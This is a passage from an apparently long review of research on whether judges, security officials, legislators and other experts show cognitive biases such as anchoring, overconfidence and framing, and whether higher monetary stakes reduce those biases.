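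The dice experiment, however, used junior lawyers rather than experienced judges. *Blind or Biased?* (2006), Englich's review of her own experiments, says the people who rolled the dice had their first experience of criminal cases. Kahneman's popular account, as reproduced on the quotation site Quotewise, describes them as German judges with more than fifteen years on the bench, who sentenced a shoplifter to about eight months after rolling a 9 and five months after a 3. The practicing judges and prosecutors, who averaged thirteen years of experience, took part in a companion experiment, where the instructions stated that the prosecutor's demand was a random number. *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, 2006) reports both experiments.

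The companion experiment still supports the claim that irrelevant numbers sway experienced professionals, though Englich concedes that some participants may not have believed the number was random. She and her colleagues used the dice to remove that doubt. Of the junior lawyers, 79 percent said the number they rolled was irrelevant to their decision, but it affected the sentences they gave.

Englich's group also tested anchors from sources a judge might conceivably meet. In one experiment, a first-year computer science student played the prosecutor. Mussweiler, Englich and Strack report in *Anchoring effect* that judges sentenced a defendant to almost 8 months more when the student demanded 34 months than when he demanded 12. That increase is over a third of the difference between the demands. A journalist's question and a heckler's shout had similar effects.

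### Whether experts do better than lay people

Bystranowski and colleagues combined 29 studies of anchoring in legal decisions, covering 2,177 legal professionals and 6,372 lay people. In experiments that compared people given a number with people given none, the average effect was 0.49 for professionals and 0.64 for lay people. In experiments that compared people given a high number with people given a low one, it was 0.84 for professionals and 0.94 for lay people. Professionals were slightly less affected in both types of experiment, but neither difference was statistically significant.

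Legal professionals clearly show a bias in the same direction as lay people, but its relative size is much less certain. In the first set of experiments, the 95 percent intervals ran from 0.30 to 0.67 for professionals and from 0.41 to 0.86 for lay people, so professionals could be less than half as biased as lay people or somewhat more biased. Judges and lay people also mostly read different cases in different studies, so this is not a paired comparison. The professional group includes 244 law students, whom Bystranowski and colleagues put there because too few studies had used law students to form a separate group. An earlier meta-analysis of negotiation that they cite found the same pattern, with a smaller anchoring effect in professional negotiators that fell short of significance.

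For comparison, *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effects from all kinds of participants and tasks, reports an average effect of 0.825 on nearly the same scale. The effects for lawyers and judges are neither unusually large nor unusually small compared with that literature.

Experts don't consistently do better on tasks from their daily work than on puzzles that only look professional. Disregarding inadmissible evidence, for example, is part of a trial judge's job. *Misjudging* (Guthrie, 2007) describes an experiment by Landsman and Rakos that tested this with judges and jurors in Ohio. The plaintiff had been burned while pouring gasoline on a fire and blamed the maker of the container. Some participants also learned that the company had later sent out a safety warning, which the court had excluded from evidence. Knowing about the warning raised the share who held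 the company liable from 0 to 25 percent among judges and from 9 to 27 percent among jurors, so it affected judges at least as much as jurors.

A second experiment that Guthrie reports is weaker evidence than it looks. Judges decided a contract dispute, and some first listened to a recording of a privileged conversation in which the plaintiff admitted to his lawyer that he had never asked for what he was now claiming. Of the judges who did not hear the recording, 25 of 45 ruled for the plaintiff, compared with 7 of the 24 who heard it and ruled it inadmissible. The gap is 26 percentage points, but the 95 percent interval runs from about 3 to 50. The 24 judges were also a self-selected group, because they had chosen to exclude the recording, and they may have differed from colleagues who would have admitted it.

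Magistrate judges showed smaller framing effects and did better on the inverse fallacy, which are the clearest advantages for experts in these experiments. The sources disagree about whether expertise reduces anchoring. Rachlinski and colleagues write that experience reduces the effect without eliminating it, citing experiments on how much people know about the quantity they are estimating. Englich found that experienced judges were as biased as junior lawyers but felt more certain.

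The two findings can both be true. Someone who knows the price of a textbook will give little weight to an absurd suggestion about it. A judge with twenty years on the bench has passed many sentences, but nobody has told her which ones were correct. This experience gives her confidence and a sense of the usual range, but not the regular corrections that weather forecasters get. Years of service are therefore a poor measure of expertise for this purpose. A better one is whether the work has taught the professional the right answer to this type of question.

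### What a written case leaves out

Mellers and colleagues summarize the view of critics who reject vignettes altogether because artificial tasks, given to people who may be bored and in unfamiliar surroundings, reveal little about good judgment. Defenders reply that serious professionals, who know the tasks and stake their reputations on them, make the same mistakes. This reply is only half right, because the judges Rachlinski and colleagues recruited at a judicial education conference were not staking their reputations on a questionnaire as they do on their rulings.

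A more specific objection is that experiments with written cases remove the aids that professionals rely on. A judge at work has sentencing guidelines, earlier decisions, two opposing lawyers and time to think. A doctor can order another test or ask a colleague. If these aids correct biases, an experiment without them will find biases that do not appear in decisions made in courts and hospitals.

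Northcraft and Neale tested estate agents under realistic conditions, showing them the actual house and the prices of comparable ones. Englich's group partly achieved this for judges by building cases with legal experts and including the relevant passages of the penal code, expert opinions, and statements from the victim, the defendant and witnesses. Participants judged the materials realistic and complete. Even so, their decisions in the same rape case ranged from acquittal to a sentence of five and a half years, so the file left plenty of room for disagreement.

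If missing detail caused anchoring, more detailed materials should also weaken it. Bystranowski and colleagues compared cases of up to 1,000 words with longer ones. The effect fell from 0.55 in short cases to 0.43 in long ones when measured against a control group given no number, but hardly changed (0.95 and 0.91) when high numbers were compared with low ones. Recordings of mock trials, the most lifelike format, produced effects of 1.10 and 0.87. These results give little sign that realism eliminates anchoring, although they compare different studies, and even recorded mock trials differ from real ones.

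Individual aids have a mixed record:

- **Giving reasons.** Judges often have to explain their decisions, but when researchers asked administrative law judges to do so, the number from the television show influenced them just as before.
- **An opposing number.** A defendant can answer a plaintiff's demand with a lower figure. In experiments with a no-number control, the average effect was 0.40 when a second number was present and 0.63 when it was not. In comparisons of high and low numbers, the effect was larger with a second number.
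- **Guidelines and caps.** Rachlinski and colleagues accept, in a summary for the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, that well-designed sentencing guidelines can contain the influence of irrelevant numbers. But a legal limit on damages is itself a number, and judges who knew of one awarded more.

Anyone who raises this objection therefore has to specify the aid. The objection is strong against Casscells's question, because a laboratory report that printed "2 percent chance of disease" beside a positive result would spare the doctor the calculation. It is weak against the claim that a prosecutor's demand sways sentences, since that demand is a normal part of the proceedings. Court files also show longer sentences when prosecutors demand more, though prosecutors demand more in worse cases.

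No single vignette can be fully natural and also prove that the judge made an error. A number rolled on dice is certain to be meaningless, but Rachlinski and colleagues worry that judges found the procedure too strange to take seriously. A settlement offer is realistic, but it contains information, so a judge may reasonably be influenced by it.

### Small samples and selective publication

Judges and surgeons are hard to recruit, so experiments on them tend to be small. Englich and Mussweiler's three 2001 experiments had 19, 44 and 16 participants, and the estimated effects were 1.58, 0.58 and 0.92. In the third experiment, the 95 percent interval included zero. The participants in the first were trial judges, but according to the teaching site InThinking, they averaged only nine months of experience. Samples this small can't establish that experienced judges are exactly as biased as beginners.

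Small samples are more misleading when journals prefer significant results. Suppose the true effect is d = 0.40 and many teams each test 52 people, half of them in each group. The standard error of d is about √(4/52) ≈ 0.28, so only estimates above roughly 1.96 × 0.28 ≈ 0.54 are significant. About 30 percent of the teams will get an estimate that large. If journals publish only those estimates, the average published effect will be about 0.72, nearly twice the true effect, even though no team has done anything wrong. With 400 people per experiment, almost every team would find a significant effect, and the published average would be close to 0.40.

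Bystranowski and colleagues found signs that small studies with weak results were missing from the legal experiments. They used trim-and-fill, a method that looks for such a shortage and estimates what the average effect would be without it. The correction lowered the effect from 0.58 to 0.40 in experiments with a no-number control, and from 0.91 to 0.62 in comparisons of high and low numbers. In both cases the apparent effect shrank by roughly a third but remained substantial.

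These corrections work badly when true effects vary between studies, as they do here, and the few unpublished results that Bystranowski and colleagues obtained were not clearly smaller than the published ones. But other research on anchoring gives similar reasons for caution. In *Anchoring in Economics*, Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2020) reviewed 53 studies of how arbitrary numbers affect the prices people would pay or accept, and noted that early studies found strong effects while later results were weaker and less consistent. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* also reports extensive publication bias, though the average effect stays large after correction.

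A single striking figure can mislead even without publication bias. In experiments on international arbitrators by Franck and colleagues, one test produced an anchoring effect of 1.75, while the others, with about as many participants each, produced effects between 0.03 and 0.36. Depending on which tests they read, someone could conclude that arbitrators are extraordinarily easy to anchor or nearly immune. The corrected averages of 0.40 and 0.62 are better starting points than any one experiment for estimating how strongly a number will sway a particular legal professional, although an experiment on that professional's own task is better still.

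## Checking evidence on politicians, diplomats and security officials

Political scientists have run many paired experiments on officials and ordinary citizens, a comparison that most research on judges lacks. In *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022), Joshua Kertzer combined 26 of these studies in a meta-analysis. The elite participants were current or former politicians, civil servants, military officers and people in similar positions.

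### How often elites and the public respond differently

Kertzer compared how 162 treatments, such as reading a newspaper op-ed, affected elites and the public. According to Guntermann and Lenz, who reanalyzed his data, the effects on the two groups differed significantly in 39 cases, or 24 percent. Even if the groups always responded alike, about eight of the 162 differences would be significant at the usual 5 percent level by chance. Kertzer therefore applied a correction that limits the share of false positives among significant results, which left 19 differences, or 11.7 percent.

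Many of the elite samples were small, so the 88 percent of cases without a significant difference don't show that elites and the public respond alike. Guntermann and Lenz also checked whether the result depended on questionable cases by removing 23 treatments that were placebos, had nothing to do with politics, or only tested whether an experiment had worked as intended. The share of significant differences stayed at 12 percent. When they combined similar treatments within each study, it rose to 21 of 90, or 23 percent. They concluded that Kertzer's finding held up under these checks.

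The main qualification is that many treatments had no detectable effect on either group. Only 28 significantly affected the public, and only 30 significantly affected elites. The effects on the two groups differed significantly for 43 percent of the treatments that affected the public and 63 percent of those that affected elites. The 63 percent figure probably overstates the gap, because significant effects in small samples tend to be exaggerated, which makes elites look more different from the public. So neither 12 nor 63 percent is a good estimate of how often elites respond differently.

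Guntermann and Lenz marked which treatments tested well-established psychological biases. Their counts imply that 5 of these 24 treatments affected elites and the public differently before any correction, compared with 27 of the other 66. Elites therefore seem to resemble the public more in their biases than in their reactions to political content, although 24 treatments are too few to say how closely.

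### Overconfidence among security officials

Measuring overconfidence requires many probability estimates about questions with known answers. Friedman (2025) collected 63,130 such estimates from 1,894 national security officials for *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*. The officials came from more than forty NATO allies and partners and were studying at four advanced military colleges. About three quarters were serving officers, and the rest were civilians from foreign ministries, intelligence agencies and other departments.

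Each survey asked officials how likely it was that each of 30 to 40 statements was true, such as that NATO's members spend more on defense than the rest of the world combined. Most officials answered in percentages. Statements they gave a 90 percent chance were true 57 percent of the time, and those they gave a 10 percent chance were true 32 percent of the time. Even when they said they were certain, by answering 0 or 100 percent, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

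The officials did have useful knowledge, since the statements they rated as likelier were true more often. Their overconfidence cancelled the benefit, which a Brier score makes visible. This score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the statement is true, 0 if it is false), averaged over all answers, and lower is better. For statements that are true 57 percent of the time, the average scores are:

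- Answering 90 percent: 0.57 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.43 × (0 − 0.9)² ≈ 0.354
- Answering 57 percent: 0.57 × (1 − 0.57)² + 0.43 × (0 − 0.57)² ≈ 0.245
- Answering 50 percent: 0.25

The officials scored 0.280 on average, and 68 percent of them scored worse than 0.25, the score they would have received by answering "50 percent" to every question.

Friedman compared the officials with 775 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, who took the same survey as one class at the US National War College. In both groups, 55 percent of the statements rated 80 percent likely to be true were true. Of the statements rated 95 percent likely, 62 percent were true for the officials and 55 percent for the online group. The officials' figures come from all nineteen classes, which did not all answer the same questions, so the comparison supports the claim that officials are roughly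 as overconfident as the public, but not a precise ratio.

The study provides less evidence about diplomats. Friedman found no significant difference between civilian and military participants, but the civilian group combines foreign ministry staff with intelligence officers and others.

### The bias toward false positives

The officials' estimates were less accurate for statements they thought were probably true than for those they thought were probably false. They were off by 33 points when they gave a statement a 90 percent chance of being true, and by 22 points when they gave it a 10 percent chance. The difference could have come from how Friedman had worded the statements, so he ran an experiment to find out.

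Half of the participants estimated the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and the other half estimated the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The two average estimates should add up to 100 percent, or slightly less to allow for a tie. Across 280 questions of this kind, the average total was 110 percent, and 244 of the totals exceeded 100 percent. Officials tended to overrate whichever possibility the question mentioned.

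Friedman suggests two reasons. It may be easier to imagine how something could be true than how it could be false, or people may tend to agree with what a questioner puts to them. Either way, a minister who asks "How likely is it that they are building a bomb?" may get a higher estimate than one who asks about all the plausible explanations together. Friedman gives the example of the aluminum tubes Iraq was importing in 2002. US analysts concluded that the tubes were for enriching uranium, but they were for conventional rockets.

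### What two minutes of training changed

Before the survey, Friedman also told a random group of 689 officials that earlier participants had been overconfident and that almost everyone would have scored better by being less certain, and showed them a graph of the results. The officials spent an average of two minutes on this information. Their average Brier score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the 643 officials who did not receive it.

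The improvement is about a quarter of a standard deviation, which is large for two minutes of training. But the trained group scored worse than 0.25, so a typical member would still have done better by answering "50 percent" to every question. Greater caution accounted for 91 percent of the improvement. The training told officials which way to adjust their answers, and they did so immediately afterwards. Each official took only one survey, so the experiment cannot show whether the effect lasts or carries over to their work.

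### Forecasts in real intelligence reports

Intelligence analysts whose forecasts went through a normal review made the opposite error. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, examined 1,514 forecasts from a Canadian government unit covering the Middle East and Africa. Fifteen analysts wrote them between 2005 and 2011 for reports to senior officials. In internal versions of the reports, the analysts gave their forecasts numerical probabilities, such as a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to start a war within six months. Experts from outside the unit later judged whether the forecast events had happened.

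The analysts' forecasts fell on the correct side of 50 percent in 94 percent of cases, and their average Brier score was 0.074. The forecasts were also underconfident. Events the analysts called likely happened more often than stated, and events they called unlikely happened less often. Mandel and Barnes found that treating a 75 percent forecast as 90 percent, and adjusting the others similarly, reduced the average calibration error from 12.7 to 4.6 percentage points. They had chosen this adjustment using the same forecasts, so it might work less well on new ones.

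Mandel and Barnes left out many forecasts, because about 16 percent had no number attached and about a fifth of the rest had no clear outcome. In one check, they treated the forecasts without numbers as 50 percent forecasts, and in another, they gave the unclear outcomes intermediate values. The average Brier score stayed below 0.10 in both checks, so these exclusions don't explain the good result.

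The two studies measured different things:

| | Friedman's surveys | Mandel and Barnes's records |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,894 officers and civilian officials | 15 analysts who specialized in the region |
| Choice of questions | Researcher, with the colleges' approval | Analysts, in the course of their work |
| Preparation | A quick answer without looking anything up | Research, consultation and a manager's review |
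| Consequences | Private feedback | An assessment for senior decision-makers |
| Result | Overconfident | Underconfident |

Friedman describes his data as a measure of intuition, the first step in an official's thinking, whereas the Canadian forecasts were the product of an organization. A manager reviewed each forecast and had the final say on how to classify it, and other experts usually commented on the draft. Mandel and Barnes suggest that analysts became cautious because they had to defend their forecasts to several skeptical audiences. They note in support that underconfidence was greater on the subjects that mattered most to policymakers. But nobody recorded the analysts' estimates before review, so researchers cannot separate the effect of review from that of expertise, preparation or accountability.

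The choice of questions could also explain part of the contrast. People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. A survey writer may prefer statements with surprising answers, whereas an analyst can leave out a forecast that seems too uncertain to be useful. Mandel and Barnes reply that in their data, underconfidence was greater for the harder forecasts, the reverse of the usual pattern. This is a good reply, but it compares forecasts within the same reports, and even the harder ones may have been easier than Friedman's questions.

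Other intelligence records are less encouraging than the Canadian ones. Friedman cites Nicholas Miller's study of 199 US intelligence judgments about nuclear proliferation, which were quite overconfident at first but improved over time. Stastny and Lehner found that 99 forecasts by US analysts were overconfident on some subjects, underconfident on others and poorly calibrated overall. Most intelligence organizations don't track the accuracy of their forecasts (Mandel and Irwin, 2021, *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*), so nobody knows which of these results is typical.

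A correction that suits one kind of judgment can make another worse. Friedman advises officials to treat a feeling of 90 percent confidence as closer to 60 percent, and to discount other people's advice in the same way. That is reasonable for a colonel's quick answer in a meeting, but applying it to the Canadian unit's forecasts would make underconfident judgments even less confident.

The choice between the two studies therefore depends on how the official reached the judgment. Senior officials do not always follow a careful process. Friedman argues that senior members of the George W. Bush administration relied on intuition when they assumed that US forces could easily stabilize Iraq after the invasion. If he is right, the surveys are the better guide to that judgment, even though the administration had large intelligence agencies.

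### Legislators

Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017), in *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, gave decision tasks to several hundred sitting legislators in Belgium, Canada and Israel. They concluded that politicians are as prone to common biases as other people, or more so. The detailed results in *Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”* support this conclusion better for some biases than for others:

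| Task | Legislators | Citizens |
|---|---|---|
| Disease problem: chose the gamble when the options described gains | 41% | 36% |
| Disease problem: chose the gamble when the options described losses | 80% | 71% |
| Chose whichever economic plan the question called the status quo | 67% | 64% |
| Voted to extend a loan program that had lost money | 84% | 71% |

The disease problem gives the clearest result. Changing the wording shifted legislators' choices by 39 percentage points and citizens' choices by 35. The effect on legislators is far too large to be due to chance, but the comparison with citizens is less precise. Given the sample of about 150 legislators, their framing effect could be roughly 10 points smaller than the citizens' or nearly 20 points larger.

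The status quo task also isolates a bias. Some participants read that current policy would produce 3 percent growth with a 3 percent budget deficit, and that the alternative would produce 5 percent of each. The others read the same figures with the two policies swapped. If participants had no attachment to the status quo, the share choosing it should average 50 percent across the two versions. The average was well above that for both legislators and citizens, and the three-point difference between them could be due to chance. The data therefore show that legislators have a status quo bias, but not that theirs is stronger than citizens'.

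The loan program is the main evidence that politicians do worse, but it is weaker than it looks. It was meant to test the sunk-cost effect, the tendency to keep investing because of what has already been spent. The government had put $500 million into loans for small businesses and was either $50 million or $200 million short of recovering it. Officials now wanted another $100 million, and they projected that the government would recover both this money and the shortfall in full. Anyone who believed this projection had a good reason to vote yes, regardless of past spending.

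A sunk-cost effect should also grow with the amount already lost, but 86 percent of legislators voted to extend the program when the shortfall was $50 million and 81 percent when it was $200 million. Sheffer and colleagues see escalation of commitment in the legislators' greater willingness than citizens to continue. It could also mean that legislators trust officials' projections more, or like loan programs more. Political views explain only part of the gap, since even legislators who opposed government intervention in the economy voted for the extension more often than citizens did.

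In a fourth task, legislators and citizens chose between building a community center soon with $10 million and waiting two years for a larger sum. Legislators wanted about $14.3 million to wait and citizens about $14.6 million. This choice is a preference with no correct answer, but legislators did better on consistency. As the sum rose, 30 percent of them gave inconsistent answers, compared with about half of the citizens.

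Some of the citizens' advantage may come from how the researchers collected the answers. Sheffer and Loewen write in Good Authority's *This fallacy helps explain why Republicans have pursued such unpopular policies* (2018) that they interviewed the legislators face to face for about an hour. The citizens answered online, where it is easier to stop paying attention. If inattentive citizens missed the change of wording in the disease problem, their framing effect would have been smaller, making legislators look more biased by comparison.

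### Where experience may make things worse

Reyna and colleagues (2014), in *Developmental Reversals in Risky Decision Making*, gave 30 risky choices, described as gains and as losses, to intelligence agents, college students and older adults. The agents showed larger framing effects than the students and were more confident in their decisions. Reyna and colleagues attribute the larger framing effects to intuition built up through experience. The result contradicts the common assumption that professionals in serious jobs must be less biased. But the comparison cannot by itself show that the job caused the difference, because agents and students also differ in age, and agents chose the work and were selected for it.

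Politicians may also be harder to correct. In *Motivated reasoning and policy information*, Christensen and Moynihan (2024) studied motivated reasoning, the tendency to interpret evidence to fit what one already believes. Experiments of this kind may show participants performance figures for two suppliers of a public service, with only one correct reading. Christensen and Moynihan found that politicians and the public both let their political attitudes affect how they read such information. When politicians had to justify their evaluations, they relied more on their attitudes and less on the information.

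This seems to conflict with Mandel and Barnes's view that accountability made analysts more careful, but the two groups faced different audiences. An analyst's manager wants the forecast to be right and can send it back. A politician who has to give reasons can draw on prepared arguments for a position that supporters already share. Neither study tested this explanation directly, but it is a reason to ask to whom an official is accountable, and for what, before assuming that accountability reduces bias.

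In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (2023), Vivalt and Coville found that policymakers revised their beliefs about development programs more after good news from research than after bad news, and paid too little attention to how uncertain the results were. An official with these habits could be too optimistic about a program even after reading every evaluation of it.

Elites also misjudge the public. In *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (Kertzer, Busby and colleagues, 2026), foreign policy elites underestimated Americans' support for engagement abroad, mainly because they stereotyped the public as isolationist rather than because they assumed others shared their own views. Guntermann and Lenz describe a study by Rosenzweig in which citizens expected voters to reject candidates who supported political violence, while politicians thought such support might even help. A laboratory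 study of students would not have revealed either mistake, because both depend on what people in politics believe about voters.

### Who takes part

Studies of officials differ greatly in how far volunteering can distort their results. In most of the classes Friedman surveyed, more than 90 percent of officials took part, so refusals can hardly explain his results. The colleges included the survey in their core courses, and the officials had a reason to cooperate because they received feedback on their own answers.

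Participation varied much more among legislators. Sheffer and colleagues' supporting materials show that the first round of interviews included 85 of the 100 members from Dutch-speaking parties in Belgium's Chamber of Representatives, but only 43 of the 308 members of Canada's House of Commons. Conservatives held 54 percent of the Canadian seats but made up 33 percent of the sample, while the left-wing New Democrats held 33 percent and made up 51 percent. Claims about Canadian legislators in general therefore need more caution than claims about Belgian legislators.

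The Belgian data help check whether the framing result depends on which legislators volunteered. Changing the wording moved Belgian legislators from 41 to 83 percent and Belgian citizens from 32 to 74 percent, a shift of 42 points in both groups. Most of the eligible legislators took part, so those who refused would have had to respond very differently to remove the effect.

Rank also limits who takes part. Peez ran a paired experiment on the war in Ukraine with 253 staffers from the US executive branch, who are much easier to recruit than the cabinet members they serve. Even when a survey reaches a senior politician's office, an assistant may fill it in, which Guntermann and Lenz give as a reason to prefer in-person interviews.

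Experimenters almost never sample heads of government. Each country has only one or two people who could qualify, their aides protect their time, and they have little to gain from a test whose result could embarrass them. Even if every leader cooperated, there would be too few for a precise estimate. If 200 leaders answered the disease problem, 100 in each version, the estimated framing effect would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way. A sample that size would be large enough to detect an effect as large as the legislators', but too small to show whether leaders were moderately more or less biased than the people who elected them.

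The best available evidence about a president or prime minister therefore comes from studies of legislators and senior officials. It gives good reason to expect a leader to show framing effects and, when answering quickly, overconfidence. It is much less informative about how large these biases would be, because leaders have gone through more rounds of selection than legislators and usually hear from advisers before they decide.

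## Checking whether higher stakes remove the bias

The judges, doctors and legislators who answered researchers' questionnaires lost nothing by answering badly. Anyone who expects them to do better with a real defendant or a real budget is assuming that they would try harder and that trying harder would help. People usually do try harder when the stakes are higher. To test whether the extra effort helps, researchers offer participants different amounts of money for correct answers.

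### Early tests with money

David Grether and Charles Plott were among the first economists to run such tests, and they hoped to make a bias called preference reversal disappear. In a preference reversal, someone chooses one bet over another but puts a higher price on the bet they turned down. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), Grether and Plott described their experiments as an attempt to "discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics".

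Suppose bet A gives a 90 percent chance of $10 and bet B a 10 percent chance of $80. A woman chooses A over B but values A at $7 and B at $8. Either ranking is a reasonable matter of taste, but she can't consistently hold both. If she acted on all these judgments, she would pay $8 for B, swap it for A and sell A for $7, leaving her with no bet and a dollar less than she started with.

Payment did not remove preference reversals. Collins and James (2015) write that the reversals persisted despite the changes in method that Grether and Plott tried, although Cox and Grether made them less common in 1996. Grether and Plott even observed more reversals with payment than without it, but later work cast doubt on the measure used in that comparison.

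*The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments* (Camerer and Hogarth, 1999) reviewed 74 studies that compared unpaid participants with paid ones, or low payments with higher ones. Most often, payment made no difference to average performance. When it did, the change usually came from paying people something instead of nothing, and raising an existing payment had little further effect. Higher payments often reduced the spread of answers, probably because fewer people answered carelessly. Payment can therefore make a bias easier to detect without reducing it.

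Camerer and Hogarth knew of no replicated study in which higher payments alone had eliminated a violation of rational choice. They did find studies in which payment weakened a bias, including some on anchoring. They chose many of the studies in their informal review because they happened to know them. They also counted results instead of combining them, so they could have missed small improvements that no single study was large enough to detect.

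Choices can also improve under higher stakes without judgment improving. In Kroll, Levy and Rapoport's study of investment choices, participants chose portfolios closer to the best available one when more money was at stake. Other writers often cite this as proof that stakes improve judgment. Camerer and Hogarth point out that the larger sums may simply have made participants more cautious, which could have moved them toward the better portfolios.

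### A month's income for a correct answer

Few early experiments offered enough money to satisfy critics concerned with decisions such as house purchases or corporate mergers. Enke and colleagues ran their experiment in Nairobi because they could afford to offer students there a bonus that mattered. Each of the 1,236 students first answered two questions on one bias for no bonus. They then learned that they could earn a bonus on two more questions about a different bias. The bonus was $1.30 in some sessions and $130 in others, while the median student's monthly income was about $120. The researchers paid for only one of the two questions, picked at random, so a correct answer had a one-in-two chance of earning the bonus.

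Two of the six tasks used base-rate questions such as the mammography problem, one with percentages and the other with counts and a diagram. Another two used the Wason selection task, which tests how people check a rule. In the harder version, four cards show 3, 8, green and brown, and the rule says that every card with an even number on one side is green on the other. The student should turn over only the 8 and the brown card, but many people turn over the green one, which cannot break the rule. The easier version has the same logic, but the student has to enforce a drinking age of 18 in a bar and should check a beer drinker's age and a 16-year-old's drink.

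The fifth task was the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have an obvious but wrong answer. In one question, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. Most people think of 10 shillings for the ball, but the answer is 5. The last task tested anchoring. The last digit of a student's phone number determined whether they saw a number near 20 or near 80 before estimating, for example, how many minutes light takes to travel from the Sun to Jupiter.

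The $130 bonus made students work harder. They spent 39 percent longer on each question than students offered $1.30, or about 72 extra seconds. The smaller bonus had almost no effect on response times compared with no bonus. But the extra time did little for accuracy:

| Task | Correct for $1.30 | Change for $130, in points | Largest gain the data allow, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive Reflection Test | 38% | +9.9 | 18 |
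| Base rates, as percentages | 11% | −2.7 | 4 |
| Base rates, as counts | 25% | +7.5 | 18 |
| Selection task, cards | 19% | −4.8 | 3 |
| Selection task, drinking age | 59% | +2.8 | 14 |

The last column gives the upper end of the 95 percent interval for the change. Only the gain on the Cognitive Reflection Test was statistically significant. In the anchoring task, increasing the anchor by 10 raised estimates by about 4.9 with the small bonus and 5.1 with the large one. Even with $130 at stake, error rates ranged from 40 to 90 percent.

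The data rule out gains of more than 3 or 4 points on the two abstract tasks, which is strong evidence that money doesn't help much on them. The evidence is weaker for the counts and drinking-age versions, where the true gain could be as large as the one on the Cognitive Reflection Test. That gain is itself uncertain, because with six tasks there is roughly a one-in-four chance of at least one significant result even if the bonus has no effect.

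Enke and colleagues measured how far answers were from the correct one, and the large bonus did not reduce that distance either. They checked this because students earned the bonus on the base-rate questions only if they came within 2 percentage points of the right answer. A student who improved from 80 to 40 percent but was still outside that range would have earned nothing and counted as no better.

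Specialists expected higher stakes to improve performance more than they did. Enke and colleagues showed 68 people, 45 of them researchers and the rest Harvard students who knew experimental economics, how the experiment's participants had performed without a bonus, and asked them to predict performance with a small and a large bonus. On average, the forecasters expected performance to rise by about a quarter with the small bonus and by another quarter with the large one. They correctly predicted that the biases would not disappear, but more than half of their forecasts fell outside the 95 percent interval around the actual result, and nine in ten of those were too high. An economist's confidence that large stakes greatly reduce a bias is therefore weak evidence that they do.

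### Choices without a correct answer

Higher stakes affect preferences more clearly. Enke and colleagues cite Binswanger's 1980 experiments with gambles in rural India and Holt and Laury's 2002 study of risk aversion as examples of behavior that changes with the stakes. Camerer and Hogarth found that real payments, when they affected choices between gambles, almost always made people more cautious. In another study they reviewed, 31 percent of participants said they would buy a product such as a juicer or a calculator, but only 9 percent did when they had to pay.

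For *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games* (2011), Andersen and colleagues had people in Indian villages play the ultimatum game and raised the pot a thousandfold, up to about a year's income. They designed the game to encourage unfair offers so that they could see how people responded. *On Varying the Stakes in Ultimatum Games (2011)* (2015), a blog summary, reports that players refused more than a quarter of the offers when a month's income was at stake, but only one of 24 at the highest stakes, even though proposers were offering a smaller share of the pot. With so few offers, the true refusal rate at those stakes could be as high as about 20 percent.

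In *Raising the Stakes in the Ultimatum Game*, Cameron found a similar change in Indonesia, with pots worth up to three times a participant's monthly spending. Responders became more willing to accept a given percentage of the pot, but proposers hardly changed their offers.

Refusing a low offer is not a miscalculation, so these results don't show that a banker with a lot at stake will avoid base-rate neglect.

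Some apparent errors are partly preferences. In one type of experiment, participants repeatedly bet on whether a red or a green light will come on. If red comes up 60 percent of the time, always betting on red wins 60 percent of the bets. Many people instead bet on red about 60 percent of the time, which wins only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52 percent. They move toward always betting on red when the payments rise. Camerer and Hogarth suggest that participants find the task boring and give up a little money for variety. If so, higher stakes reduce the apparent error by making variety more expensive, but they may not help someone who has miscalculated.

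### Game shows and pressure

Television game shows offer prizes that few researchers could afford. Economists have studied, for example, bidding on *The Price Is Right* and anchoring on *Jeopardy!*. Enke and colleagues note that such studies generally find biases despite the large prizes, but don't carefully compare contestants' decisions with the same decisions at ordinary stakes. The studies are therefore good evidence that a bias can survive large stakes, but much weaker evidence about how the money affected it, especially as contestants also have to decide quickly in front of an audience.

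High stakes can make performance worse. In *Large Stakes and Big Mistakes*, Ariely, Gneezy and colleagues (2009) offered 87 residents of a rural Indian town money for doing well at six games of memory, motor skill and puzzle-solving. The top prize for each game was 4, 40 or 400 rupees, and 400 rupees was close to what an average rural resident spent in a month. Participants earned 35 percent of the maximum at the lowest stakes, 37 percent at the middle level and 20 percent at the highest. The decline was clear overall, but it was statistically significant on its own in only three of the six games.

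Ariely and colleagues then tested 24 students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. With up to $300 at stake instead of $30, the students did worse at finding pairs of numbers that add up to 10 but better at pressing two keys alternately as fast as possible. Being watched had a similar effect to a large prize. In a third experiment, students at the University of Chicago solved an average of 1.16 out of 3 anagrams in private and 0.67 with others watching.

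None of these tasks measures a judgment bias, so the results don't show that high stakes make people more prone to anchoring or base-rate neglect. In Nairobi, where students worked unobserved and had more time than they needed, the large bonus did not significantly worsen any result. Choking under pressure is a bigger concern for someone who has to judge quickly and in public, such as a minister answering questions during a crisis, than for an analyst with a week to write a report.

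### Why effort needs a method

Camerer and Hogarth explain the mixed effects of payment by comparing thinking to production. Mental effort is the labor, and know-how, such as formulas, rules of thumb and practice, is the capital. More effort helps little if people lack the know-how a task requires, or if the task is so easy that everyone already does it well.

Payment can therefore affect two similar tasks differently. In a study by Libby and Lipe, participants read a list of 28 checks that an auditor might look for in a company. Paying them for each correct answer raised the number they recalled from 9.8 to 12.0. When they only had to recognize the checks on a new list, payment raised the number from 15.8 to just 16.3. People can recall more by searching their memory for longer, but extra time helps much less when deciding whether an item looks familiar.

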